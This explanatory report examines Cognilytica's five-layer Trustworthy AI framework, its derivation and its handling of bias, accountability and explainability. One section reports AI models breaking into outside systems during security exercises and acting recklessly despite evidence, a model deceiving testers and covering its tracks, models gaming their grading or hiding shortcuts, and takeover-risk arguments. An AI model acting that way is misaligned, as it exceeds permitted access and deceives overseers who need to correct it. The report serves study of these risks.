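# Kathleen Walch and Cognilytica's Trustworthy AI Framework

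## Where the framework came from

The Trustworthy AI framework is a set of principles for building and using artificial intelligence. It has five layers: ethical, responsible, transparent, governed and explainable AI. Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer drew it up at Cognilytica, the analyst firm they founded in 2017, after reviewing more than 60 documents on AI ethics. The Project Management Institute (PMI), the professional body for project managers, bought Cognilytica in 2024 and now teaches the framework as part of CPMAI, its method and certification for running AI projects.

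### Walch, Schmelzer and Cognilytica

Walch came to AI from marketing. According to *Kathleen Walch*, her author profile at the technology publisher TechTarget, she earned a marketing degree at Loyola University, managed large direct-mail campaigns at Harte Hanks, and then founded HourlyBee, a start-up with an online scheduling system for home services. She and Schmelzer later worked together on TechBreakfast, a series of events where companies, mostly start-ups, demonstrated their products. In an interview for PMI's *Preparing Project Managers for an AI-Driven Future* (2024), Walch recalled that around 2016 AI began to appear in all the demonstrations, mostly as voice assistants. Companies that wanted to use AI had no method for running the projects, so Cognilytica developed one, CPMAI. As one would expect from founders whose work was helping organizations adopt AI, the framework consists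 of lists of things to do for people who run projects.

Walch and Schmelzer also hosted the podcast AI Today, and Walch wrote columns for Forbes and TechTarget. According to the TechTarget profile, she chaired the AI working group at ATARC, a US forum on government technology, and in 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) selected her for an expert group on AI risk and accountability. The OECD's community page, *Kathleen Walch*, describes her work at Cognilytica and the podcast but does not mention the group, so the evidence for her membership is her TechTarget author biography.

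PMI announced the acquisition on 19 September 2024, at its Global Summit in Los Angeles. According to PMI's *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), Cognilytica's certifications and courses became part of PMI's range, PMI's members gained access to the podcast and thousands of other items, and both founders joined the staff. The announcement does not give a price. On the same day, Cognilytica (2024) told its listeners that the two founders had joined PMI's senior leadership team. In the later interview, Schmelzer explained the deal by saying that many people who sought the CPMAI certificate already held PMI's main credential. Walch stressed the "respect and legitimacy" that PMI would lend to the method.

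By February 2026 her title was Director, AI Engagement and Community. In QRP International's *PMI and AI* (2026), an interview with a training company, she described the job as a mix of strategy, education and community-building. The current home page of PMI's *AI Today Podcast* lists her as the only host. She was still presenting for PMI in July 2026, when *Making the AI Standard Real* (2026), a webinar on the institute's AI standard, listed her with Kelly Heuer.

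### Models, data and bias

"AI projects are data projects," Schmelzer said in the 2024 interview. This is because most current AI systems get their rules from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program. Suppose a bank wants software to screen loan applications. For training data, it collects several years of old applications, each with the applicant's income, debts and address, and the loan officer's decision. A training procedure runs through these records many times and adjusts numbers inside the model to bring its output closer to the officers' decisions. After training, the bank can enter a new application and get a decision.

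Flaws in the old decisions can carry over into the new ones. If the officers used to turn down sound applicants from one district, the model will tend to mark that district down too, even if nobody at the bank intended it. This is bias, a systematic skew in data or results that treats some people unfairly. A well-known real case is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) recounts a 2016 investigation by Angwin and others, which showed that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labelled higher-risk and then not re-offend. Such a skew shows up in the results even if nobody can see inside the software.

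A large model may contain millions of numbers, and no single one corresponds to a reason a person could give. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its results, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant, but cannot readily understand the reasons for them. In *A Framework for Trustworthy AI*, Schmelzer and Walch (2025) list black-box algorithms and data bias among the technical concerns their framework should address, along with social ones such as surveillance and the loss of human agency.

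Worries like these led to many documents on AI ethics. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a few notorious cases may have driven the interest: COMPAS, the first death caused by an Uber self-driving car, and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising without consent. Of the 200 ethics documents in their sample, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. AlgorithmWatch's public *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, last updated in April 2020, lists 167. A company looking for advice on AI ethics at that time had far more than anyone could follow.

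### The review of more than 60 documents

Cognilytica responded by sorting the existing frameworks. The earliest dated record of this work is a podcast episode of 28 April 2021, Cognilytica's *The State of Ethical AI Frameworks 2021* (2021). Its description mentions "recent research" on over 60 ethical AI frameworks from governments, corporations, multinational groups, non-profits and other bodies. Schmelzer and Walch give the method in four steps in a short note at the end of the 2025 article.

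They first compared the documents, then "normalized terminology", meaning they picked one term where several documents used different words for the same thing. They presumably also separated different things that shared a word, which is harder. Corrêa and colleagues quote two definitions of transparency that look alike at first. One calls for audits and a right to know about a system's purpose and limits. The other calls for letting people look "under the hood" and giving them explanations suited to their role, but it doesn't mention audits or establish a right. Anyone normalizing these definitions must decide whether they express one principle or several.

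After that, Schmelzer and Walch looked for the core principles that the documents shared. This step requires a threshold, since a principle might count as shared if it appears in all 60 documents, in half of them, or in ten. It also requires deciding how closely the documents must agree about a principle. For example, most documents in the larger review assign accountability to developers, while some extend it to users and a few to the algorithms "themselves". Finally, Schmelzer and Walch sorted what they call "vague or overlapping ideas" into layers.

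The note does not list the documents or give the rules for sorting them. Searches turn up no other published copy of either, although Cognilytica's former website may once have carried one. If AlgorithmWatch had counted 167 guidelines a year before the podcast episode, the 60-odd documents were a selection, and outsiders cannot tell how they were chosen. The sorting rules would also explain why the 2025 article puts insight into how a system reached a decision under both transparent AI and explainable AI. There may be a good reason for this, but the article does not give it.

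The missing list weakens the claim that the framework "covers the full spectrum of AI risks, responsibilities, and best practices", because its coverage depends on what the review included. None of this shows that the review was careless, and a framework can be useful to a project manager even if its derivation is unclear.

### A review of 200 documents

The study by Corrêa and colleagues, most of them based at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, is a useful comparison because it did similar work publicly. The team names three earlier studies, by Jobin and colleagues (84 documents), Fjeld and colleagues (36) and Hagendorff (21). Cognilytica's sample was therefore a respectable size for its time.

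The researchers started their own sample with two public collections, AlgorithmWatch's inventory and Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, which had 90 documents. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more documents using keywords listed in the paper, and kept only texts available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. That left 200 documents from 37 countries.

The team read the documents in two phases. In the first, ten researchers each took a share of the documents and recorded the same features for every one, including the institution, country, year, principles and the words that defined those principles. They started with a list of principles from earlier studies and merged entries that upheld similar values. They added a new principle only if it appeared more than ten times and could not fit an existing category without changing that category's definition.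 In the second phase, one team member reread all 200 documents to apply the same criteria throughout, and the group settled doubtful cases by consensus.

The outcome was 17 principles, each with a written definition. Transparency was the most frequent, and reliability and safety appeared in 78 percent of the documents. Fairness, privacy and accountability complete the top five. The other counts are less flattering to the genre:

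| Feature | Share of the 200 documents |
|---|---|
| From the United States | 29% |
| From South America, Africa and Oceania together | under 4.5% |
| Recommendations only | 56% |
| Proposing legally binding rules | 4.5% |
| Offering practical tools | 2% |

The last figure gives some support to Schmelzer and Walch's decision to write for practitioners. If hardly any of the documents contained tools for applying principles, it was still useful to turn those principles into working instructions.

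In another set of counts, the most common principle varied with the kind of author. Government bodies most often called for transparency (89.5 percent), private companies for reliability (87.5 percent) and civil-society groups for fairness (88.2 percent). A review of mostly corporate guidelines would therefore produce a somewhat different list of "shared" principles from a review of mostly government papers. Cognilytica's 60-document review included both, but the proportions are unknown.

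The two reviews also divide the subject differently. Corrêa and colleagues put transparency, explainability and auditability into one category, whereas Schmelzer and Walch divide the same material among three layers. Corrêa and colleagues also have separate categories for sustainability, children's rights and intellectual property, none of which is among the "key principles" in the 2025 article. The 60 documents may rarely have mentioned these topics, or Schmelzer and Walch may have folded them into broader ones, but this can't be determined without the missing list.

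The larger study is not a neutral measure. The researchers admit that they defined the categories subjectively, and Corrêa (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a summary for general readers, concedes that the findings "only scratch the surface" and that the choice of languages skewed the sample. The difference is that the team released its dataset and code, so a reader who thinks that audits deserve their own category can open the data and make one.

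### How the names changed

In an April 2021 episode, Cognilytica spoke only of "ethical AI frameworks", and the episode description names no layers. Cognilytica's *The Layers of Ethical AI* (2022), an episode of 3 August 2022, lists five groups under the heading of ethical and responsible AI. Cognilytica's *The Layers of Trustworthy AI* (2023), dated 9 August 2023, uses a new heading and some new names. Cognilytica's *Overview of the Comprehensive Trustworthy AI Framework* (2024), dated 19 January 2024, introduced the fuller title "Comprehensive Trustworthy AI Framework".

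| August 2022 | August 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal ethical AI | Ethical AI | Ethical AI |
| Responsible AI | Responsible AI | Responsible AI |
| Trustworthy AI | Transparent AI | Transparent AI |
| AI governance | Governed AI | Governed AI |
| Interpretable and explainable AI | Interpretable and explainable AI | Explainable AI |

In 2022, "trustworthy AI" was one of five areas, but by 2023 it had become the name of the whole framework, so the term has a narrower meaning in the older material. Transparent AI seems to have taken its place in the list. This is an inference from the order of the lists and the close match between the other four names, as Cognilytica does not mention a replacement in its episode descriptions. It also does not explain there what the old "trustworthy" area contained, so the area's principles may have moved to several layers rather than one.

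The purpose of the five groups seems to have shifted too. The 2022 description presents them as areas around which the ideas in existing ethics frameworks "tend to cluster". The 2024 description advises every organization that uses AI to write its own framework covering all five layers, and it advertises a related training course and certificate. The shift may be smaller than this suggests, because the 2022 title already contains the words "layers" and "framework".

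Since the acquisition, the framework has been called the PMI Cognilytica Trustworthy AI Framework. The stated number of documents behind it was over 60 in both 2021 and 2025, so the current version is probably based on mostly the same documents as the first, though a few may have been added.

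## Ethical and responsible AI: bias, harm and accountability

The first two layers contain 14 principles, six ethical and eight responsible. In the April 2025 article, Schmelzer and Walch call ethical AI the foundation of the whole framework. In shortened form, their principles are:

| Ethical AI | Responsible AI |
|---|---|
| Design for fairness, equity and inclusion | Set clear lines of accountability and obey the law |
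| Find and reduce harmful bias in data and models | Keep humans in the loop, especially where the stakes are high |
| Respect human dignity and rights | Ensure safety and limit unintended consequences |
| Support diversity in datasets and in the teams building AI | Set up ways to spot, escalate and fix system failures |
| Benefit broad populations, not just select groups | Do not build systems to cause major disruption to workers |
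| Maintain human control, freedom and agency | Protect personal data |
| | Design with misuse and abuse in mind |
| | Encourage thoughtful, regulated use |

Some of these are much easier to check than others. A project manager can find out in an afternoon whether a company has a procedure for reporting failures, but finding out whether a system benefits broad populations requires research, and the article includes no measure of it.

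The principle on jobs rules out only systems built to cause major disruption, so it seems to permit a system that a company built to save time, even if it then made half a department redundant. In her 2026 interview with QRP International, Walch named fear of displacement as a barrier to adopting AI and answered that AI augments project managers and does not replace them. That may reassure project managers, but the principle covers workers in general.

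### The right thing and the right way

Schmelzer and Walch distinguish the two layers: ethical AI is about "doing the right thing", and responsible AI is about "doing things the right way". In the description of an episode from AI Today Podcast's *Trustworthy AI Series*, the wording is "if you do AI, do it the right way". The hosts add that even when a use of AI is ethical, the question of how to do it remains. They also warn, there and in the description of an episode on AI safety and security, that knowing how to build or use AI is not enough.

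A hospital might use software to identify patients who need an early follow-up visit. The purpose is good, but if nobody tests the software on the hospital's own patients, or nurses have no way to report a wrong score, the hospital is doing the right thing badly. An employer could make the opposite mistake by reading its staff's private messages with well-tested software, tight security and a named manager in charge. Even with those procedures, the project would not respect the staff's dignity. Companies can use this distinction to avoid treating good procedures as proof that a project should exist.

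The lists do not follow the distinction strictly. Human control is in the ethical layer and human oversight is in the responsible one, although the two are nearly the same. Oversight and privacy fit a reading in which the ethical layer lists values and the responsible layer lists the arrangements that protect them. The principle on jobs does not fit this reading, because it concerns whether to build a system at all, yet it is in the responsible layer. The misplacement probably matters little to a team working through all 14 principles.

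### What Walch has said about bias

Walch and Schmelzer devoted a 28-minute podcast episode to bias on 10 August 2022. According to its description in AI Today Podcast's *Ethical & Responsible AI Series* (2022), the episode looks more closely at the role of data, and building systems with fairness in mind is critical. Walch told QRP International that bias mitigation is one of the things that distinguish AI projects from ordinary IT projects, and that it takes a different mindset and skill set. She therefore treats bias as part of the project manager's job.

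Neither the description nor the interview explains how a manager would recognize bias. The ethical layer calls for teams to reduce "harmful bias", and the word "harmful" is important. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) points out that AI systems often depend on bias in a broader technical sense, and that some of it is essential to getting the desired result. A lending model, for example, has to favor people who are likely to repay. The team needs a way to distinguish this useful bias from unfair bias.

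Bias can come from a model's design as well as from its data. *Strategies to reduce machine learning bias*, a TechTarget guide that Walch did not write, gives the example of a credit model optimized only for profit, which could disproportionately penalize low-income applicants. Schmelzer and Walch's phrase "data and models" is broad enough to cover this.

The guide also recommends measuring fairness and names several metrics. Demographic parity holds when the bank approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds holds when group membership doesn't change the chance of approval, either among people who would repay or among people who would not. A bank often cannot satisfy both metrics at once.

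### Testing the fairness principle on a lending system

The following example is this report's, not Cognilytica's. Two groups of 100 people apply for the same loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. The bank has a perfect predictor, software that correctly forecasts whether each applicant will repay. If the bank follows the forecasts, it approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Equalized odds holds, since everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. Demographic parity fails because the approval rates differ, at 60 and 40 percent.

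The bank could instead approve 50 people in each group, choosing those who would repay before those who would not. Demographic parity then holds, but the bank turns away ten people in group A who would have repaid and lends to ten in group B who will not repay.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repayers refused | Non-repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the predictor | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
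| Approve 40 in each | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Approve 50 in each | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Approve 60 in each | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The bank cannot avoid the errors by choosing a different equal number of approvals for each group. If it approves *n* people in each group, with *n* between 40 and 60, it refuses 60 − *n* repayers in group A and approves *n* − 40 non-repayers in group B, which always adds up to 20 errors. Raising *n* only shifts the harm from sound applicants in group A to the bank and the borrowers who default.

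Each result is defensible. Following the predictor treats alike everyone who would repay, and it spares others a debt they cannot pay. But the gap in repayment may itself come from past unfairness, such as lower pay for the same work, and then an accurate forecast passes the unfairness on. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, 2023) states that "a perfectly accurate model can cause bias harms." The framework's principle calls for "fairness, equity, and inclusion" but defines none of them, so the bank cannot use it to decide which row of the table is fair.

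Schmelzer and Walch wrote their framework for every industry, and a measure that suits loans may be wrong for cancer screening. A general framework can still require an organization to pick a measure, give its reasons and record who decided. Schmelzer and Walch come close to saying this when they write that ethical AI "doesn't provide easy answers".

This is a good defense of general frameworks but only a partial defense of the 2025 text. None of the 14 principles calls for the bank to choose a measure or write it down. The later layers add disclosure of bias and audits, but an auditor needs a stated measure to audit against. A bank could work through both lists in good faith without noticing that it had chosen a measure. One more sentence in the ethical layer would fix this.

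### Who answers for an error

Walch's clearest statement about who should decide is her August 2025 Forbes column, "Responsible AI Starts With Responsible Leadership". According to the summary on her profile at Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers, the real question is "Should we?" and it is for leaders, not engineers, to answer. For the bank, this means executives should choose the row of the table rather than leave it to whichever data scientist happened to set the approval threshold.

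The fullest statement on who is accountable when an AI system fails comes from an institution, PMI. In a July 2026 text on its AI standard, PMI (2026) holds that AI can inform decisions, but that people must interpret its output and "remain accountable for the consequences". This rules out blaming the computer, but it leaves open whether responsibility lies with the executive who approved the system, the team that chose the training data, the vendor or the loan officer who accepted the result.

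The responsible layer calls for "clear lines of accountability" but does not specify where they should run. The reply that organizations should settle such matters themselves works better here than it does for fairness, because the accountability principle includes that instruction.

Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than its place in the list of principles suggests. TechTarget's guide describes automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it, and gives loan officers as an example. An officer who has to approve 200 scores in a day formally oversees the system and will be blamed for a bad refusal, but has no real chance to prevent one. Holding someone accountable in this way is fair only if they also have the time and authority to overrule the system, and neither condition appears in the principles.

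### Everyday missteps or rogue superintelligence

Schmelzer and Walch also think harm is "less likely to come from rogue superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people and out of their control, than from everyday missteps. Their examples are untested systems, opaque data collection and a lack of accountability. They give no figures to support this view.

Hall and colleagues report that bias incidents appear to be among the most common AI incidents. TechTarget's guide describes a British government system for detecting welfare fraud that showed bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials had not checked it for bias by race or sex. The guide also cites researchers at the London School of Economics who had Google's model Gemma summarize social-care notes. From identical notes, the model described a man as having a complex medical history and a woman as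 independent, a difference that could lead to women receiving less care.

Paul Christiano put the opposing case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, which Constantin (2026) reports as about 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

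Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). More capable models learn to game the grading, and human graders become less able to notice because they can no longer follow the work they are judging. In an interview a few days later, Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

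Taken literally, the two positions are compatible. Everyday harm is already happening, so it is more likely than a takeover even by Christiano's estimates. But risk also depends on severity, and an even chance of losing control of everything would outweigh many smaller harms that are certain. Christiano's case therefore casts doubt on the further claim that a practical framework can leave superintelligence aside. His figures are one expert's judgment, and he conceded that "high risk" is hard to quantify. Still, Schmelzer and Walch were writing 19 months earlier, before the three to six months that he said had been the alarming ones.

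### The 2026 incidents

Some evidence lies between the two positions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which a model broke into outside computer systems during a security exercise. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

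So far this is an ordinary mistake, and the framework's responsible layer directly covers it. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns between the model's steps. Closer oversight might have caught the problem. The case also complicates the advice to avoid untested systems, because the harm happened during testing.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models tended to explain away signs that the outside systems were real and were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. For the case that worried them most, researchers restarted the model from points partway through the run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the proof was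 unambiguous, so a simple misunderstanding does not explain what it did.

These tests fit poorly with the 2025 article's description of AI as a tool that people can use "wisely or recklessly", because the model itself acted recklessly. The framework partly covers this, since Schmelzer and Walch list "runaway decision-making" among their concerns and ask for limits on unintended consequences. But most of their principles concern what people do with a system, and a team that read them that way could miss the danger from the model's own behavior.

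The assessment does not support Christiano's larger fear either. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and it considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The slanted reasoning also did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. In a simulated replica of one exercise, the worst model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world. It has also engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate the incidents independently.

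A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain as a careless mistake, because the testers gave the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Christiano used a UK institute test as an example in Toronto and, in Field's account, described a model that deceived the people in its way and tried to cover its tracks. Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover the UK test, which the company had not yet assessed. If putting a model online without its usual safeguards was an error of human judgment, the error would be trusting the model to behave, which is the danger Christiano was describing.

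## Transparent, governed and explainable AI

The framework's other three layers contain 22 principles. Schmelzer and Walch list eight for transparent AI, eight for governed AI and six for explainable AI. In shortened form, they are:

| Transparent AI | Governed AI | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Show design choices and decision logic to appropriate stakeholders | Set up internal structures to oversee AI | Explain decisions to users and stakeholders |
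| Be open about data sources, training inputs and assumptions | Define who manages which AI risks | Use interpretable models when possible, or add interpretability to complex ones |
| Document how the system should work | Audit behavior and outcomes | Make clear which data or factors contributed to a decision |
| Give users insight into how decisions were made | Use security controls against misuse, breaches and manipulation | Give enough insight to debug and validate the system |
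| Disclose the use of AI | Monitor compliance with policies, regulations and ethical standards | Help users build confidence in decisions |
| Make possible bias, and efforts to reduce it, visible | Make decisions and actions traceable | Offer other kinds of explanation when full transparency isn't feasible |
| Make sure users can give meaningful consent | Encourage outside certification or review where appropriate | |
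| Communicate limits and suitable uses | Document the system's life cycle, up to decommissioning | |

Transparency concerns the system as a whole. A bank that uses software to judge loan applications would disclose that it does so, what data it trained the software on, and where the software is unreliable. Explanation concerns one result, such as why the bank refused a particular applicant. The bank could publish a full account of its software yet refuse applicants without giving reasons, or give every applicant a reason without disclosing that software made the decision. Walch and Schmelzer make this distinction in *Explainable AI Concepts*, a March 2024 episode of the AI Today Podcast, whose description treats the ability to explain a decision as "separate from the notion of transparency".

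### What a lender has to disclose

Schmelzer and Walch want users, regulators and the public to be able to inspect and question a system. An applicant to the bank needs to know that AI is in use, what data it uses and where it performs poorly. A regulator also needs the design choices, the training data and evidence about bias. The decision logic is the most sensitive material, and the bank itself decides who counts as an "appropriate" stakeholder to see it. A bank with a weak model could use that word to keep the logic from everyone outside the company.

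AI Today Podcast's *Transparent AI Concepts* makes a partly commercial case for openness. People who don't know how a company built a system may not trust or use it, in which case the company will have wasted its money. The episode's description divides the layer into four topics: system transparency, bias measurement and mitigation, open systems, and disclosure and consent. The principles in the 2025 article omit open systems and call for "visibility" into bias instead of measurement. The older wording was stronger because a bank has to choose a measure before it can measure bias, and the ethical layer leaves out that step. The bank could offer some visibility just by publishing a paragraph about its efforts.

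Consent is probably the hardest of the eight principles to meet. Someone who needs a loan can tick a consent box without realistically being able to refuse, because the other local lenders all use similar software. The article calls for "meaningful consent" but not for an alternative, such as review by a loan officer, that would give the applicant a choice. Disclosures also go out of date. A description the bank wrote in January may be wrong after it retrains its model in June.

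### An exact explanation

Suppose the bank uses a points score. Every applicant starts with 600 points. The bank subtracts 40 for existing debt and 30 for a missed payment, and adds 20 for a good income. An applicant with all three gets

600 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 550,

which is below the cut-off of 580, so the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payment she would have 580 points and the bank would approve it. The table also shows what would happen if the bank raised its cut-off to 600.

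| Change to the application | Score | Cut-off of 580 | Cut-off of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 580 | Approve | Refuse |
| No debt | 590 | Approve | Refuse |
| No debt and no missed payment | 620 | Approve | Approve |

This explanation is exact because the bank uses the same sum to make its decision. A missed payment lowers the score by 30 points whatever else is in the application, so the applicant can check the claim about 580 by hand. In *The Journey to Trustworthy AI*, Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain (2024) call this kind of interpretability intrinsic, meaning that it comes with the type of model. Their example is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a chain of if-then questions.

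An exact explanation of the rule does not justify the bank's decision to deduct 30 points for a missed payment rather than 10, or to count the missed payment at all. That justification belongs to the ethical layer.

### Why a deep network is different

A deep network passes its inputs through many stages of calculation, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose such a network also gives the applicant 550 but weighs her problems differently. Debt alone would lower her score by 40 points and a missed payment alone by 10, but the two together lower it by 70. Explaining the score in terms of separate factors requires dividing the extra 20 points between them somehow.

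SHAP, a widely used method, divides them with a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

- Debt first: debt costs 40, then the missed payment costs 30.
- Missed payment first: the missed payment costs 10, then debt costs 60.
- Average: debt costs 50 and the missed payment costs 20.

The averages add up to 70, so the account looks as complete as the points score. An applicant who read that her missed payment lowered her score by 20 points would conclude that she would have scored 570 without it and still been refused the loan. But only the 40-point deduction for debt would have remained, and she would have scored 580. The averages divide up the result correctly but do not predict what happens when one factor changes.

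Anyone can list all the combinations of two factors, but a real network has too many, so the software usually estimates the averages from samples. LIME, a rival method, fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior near a particular case. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both methods to a credit model that combines decision trees with a neural network, using a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rankings agreed too weakly to rule out chance. Income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. That need not be a fault, since a low income should count against someone and a high one in their favor, but it means the bank has to check the direction for each person.

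Schmelzer and Walch's advice to use interpretable models "when possible" would avoid much of this, but how often that is possible is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* reports that Cynthia Rudin has shown that interpretable models can work just as well as black boxes. Pratama and Tseng hold that in credit, complex models have a large enough advantage that lenders will not give it up. In their own results, however, their ensemble caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a tuned random forest, which is simpler but still not easy to interpret. A bank could settle the question for its own loans by first building a points score and then measuring how much accuracy it would lose by using that instead of a more complex model.

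### What Walch has said about black boxes

Walch's interest in AI transparency predates the framework. In January 2019, she and Schmelzer interviewed Steve Eglash, who directed strategic research initiatives in Stanford's computer science department, for the AI Today Podcast episode *Tackling Transparent & Responsible AI* (2019). The 16-minute conversation covered explainable AI, responsible AI and ways to make AI systems more testable, provable and free of errors. In the episode description, the hosts call black-box decisions one of the biggest challenges with AI. The description does not state Eglash's position.

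The hosts' position became firmer. The description of AI Today Podcast's *Explainable and Interpretable AI* (2022) says that a company using an unexplainable algorithm must "obviously" still give an explanation. The description of the 2023 episode, *Explainable & Interpretable AI*, adds, "Without understandability, we don’t have trust."

This is plausible as a description of how people react. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) similarly notes that people may suspect even a reasonable decision of bias if the AI cannot explain it. But the claim goes too far if it is about when people *should* trust a system. Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because trials show that they are safe and effective. Testing and proof, both discussed in the Eglash interview, could likewise give people grounds for trusting a model whose workings they cannot understand, although an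 applicant refused by the model would still not know why.

The 2024 episode description defines explainability strictly, as the ability to explain "the exact cause-and-effect from input data to output result". It also acknowledges that few machine-learning methods, least of all deep learning, have this ability built in. The points score meets this definition, but the SHAP account of the network does not. The 2025 article allows "alternative methods" for such cases but doesn't name any or ask the organization to tell people that the resulting explanation is approximate. It should do both, because an applicant who mistakes an estimate for an exact explanation may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

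### Explanations from language models

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) points out that US credit laws require giving applicants reasons for certain decisions. A list of SHAP values would make a poor letter to an applicant, so some researchers propose using a language model to turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng tried this with phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They gave it the four main factors and the direction of each, and told it to write two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the text presented three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the SHAP and LIME values showed that they lowered it.

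One case from a small model is not enough to estimate an error rate, and a leading model of 2026 would probably do better. It is still worth checking the finished letter against the numbers rather than relying on instructions in the prompt.

When a language model makes the decision itself, the bank may have only the model's own explanation and no such numbers to check it against. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats that explanation as an "unverified rationale" until someone compares it with the measured influence of each feature. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what led to the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by changing one factor in the input and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. The explanation counts as faithful if both happen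 or neither does.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran a related test on six small open models. Each model chose among several options with short profiles, then named an option it had rejected and what that option's profile lacked. One model rejected a film, giving as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile.

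When three models chose among four options, there were about 3.6 times as many cases where only the missing fact changed the choice as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. The stated reasons therefore seem to have had some influence. The effect did not reappear reliably in the other three models, or in the first three when they had six options. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing.

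Models may also omit the shortcuts they take. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that in one small training run the share of a model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Such explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped people predict what a model would do in altered versions of a question. That would help a loan officer learn how a model tends to behave, but the applicant is asking about a decision the bank has already made.

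### When a true reason does not help

In the earlier points-score example, with the cut-off at 600, either the applicant's debt or her missed payment is now enough on its own to get her refused. If the bank mentions only the missed payment, it has told her the truth, but without that mark she would still have only 580 points and be refused again.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied this failure in seven rule systems, including US rules for public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. A language model correctly cited the assets as a reason for the refusal. A family that acted on this explanation by reducing its assets would be refused again because of the home.

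The study covers 141,750 explanations by 20 models. In cases chosen because there were several reasons for refusal, 17,859 explanations covered at least one reason completely. For 37 percent of these, the person would still be refused after changing everything the explanation cited. The strongest commercial models did much better, with explanations that pointed to a possible way to avoid refusal in 92 to 99 percent of such cases. Asking for every applicable rule helped the open models that had room to improve. Changing the question put to a checker also helped. Language models asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly everything, while a strong model asked whether acting on them would work caught the failures.

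The explainable layer calls for an organization to make clear which factors contributed to a decision. A bank that turns down an applicant could name one true factor and reasonably think it had complied. The principle would be more useful to applicants if it also called for telling them a set of changes that would together reverse the decision, where one exists.

### Audits and AI agents

The governed layer is mainly for managers, auditors and regulators. It requires an organization to set up named roles, security controls, records and audits, which AI Today Podcast's *Governed AI Concepts* (2024) presents as ways to increase oversight and accountability. An organization can document these arrangements without following them in practice. The call for outside review "where appropriate" also lets the organization decide when outsiders should review its work.

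In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that periodic audits cannot keep pace with AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. An audit usually examines documents from one moment, but agents may behave differently from run to run, start other agents and stop running when the job is done. There are also too few auditors to review each agent, and too little usable evidence.

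The bank might audit its document-collecting agent every January. If the supplier updates the underlying model in March and the agent starts to demand extra paperwork from applicants in one district, the bank won't discover this until the next audit, ten months later. Even monthly audits would have been too late to stop the break-ins that Anthropic examined, because the runs were so short.

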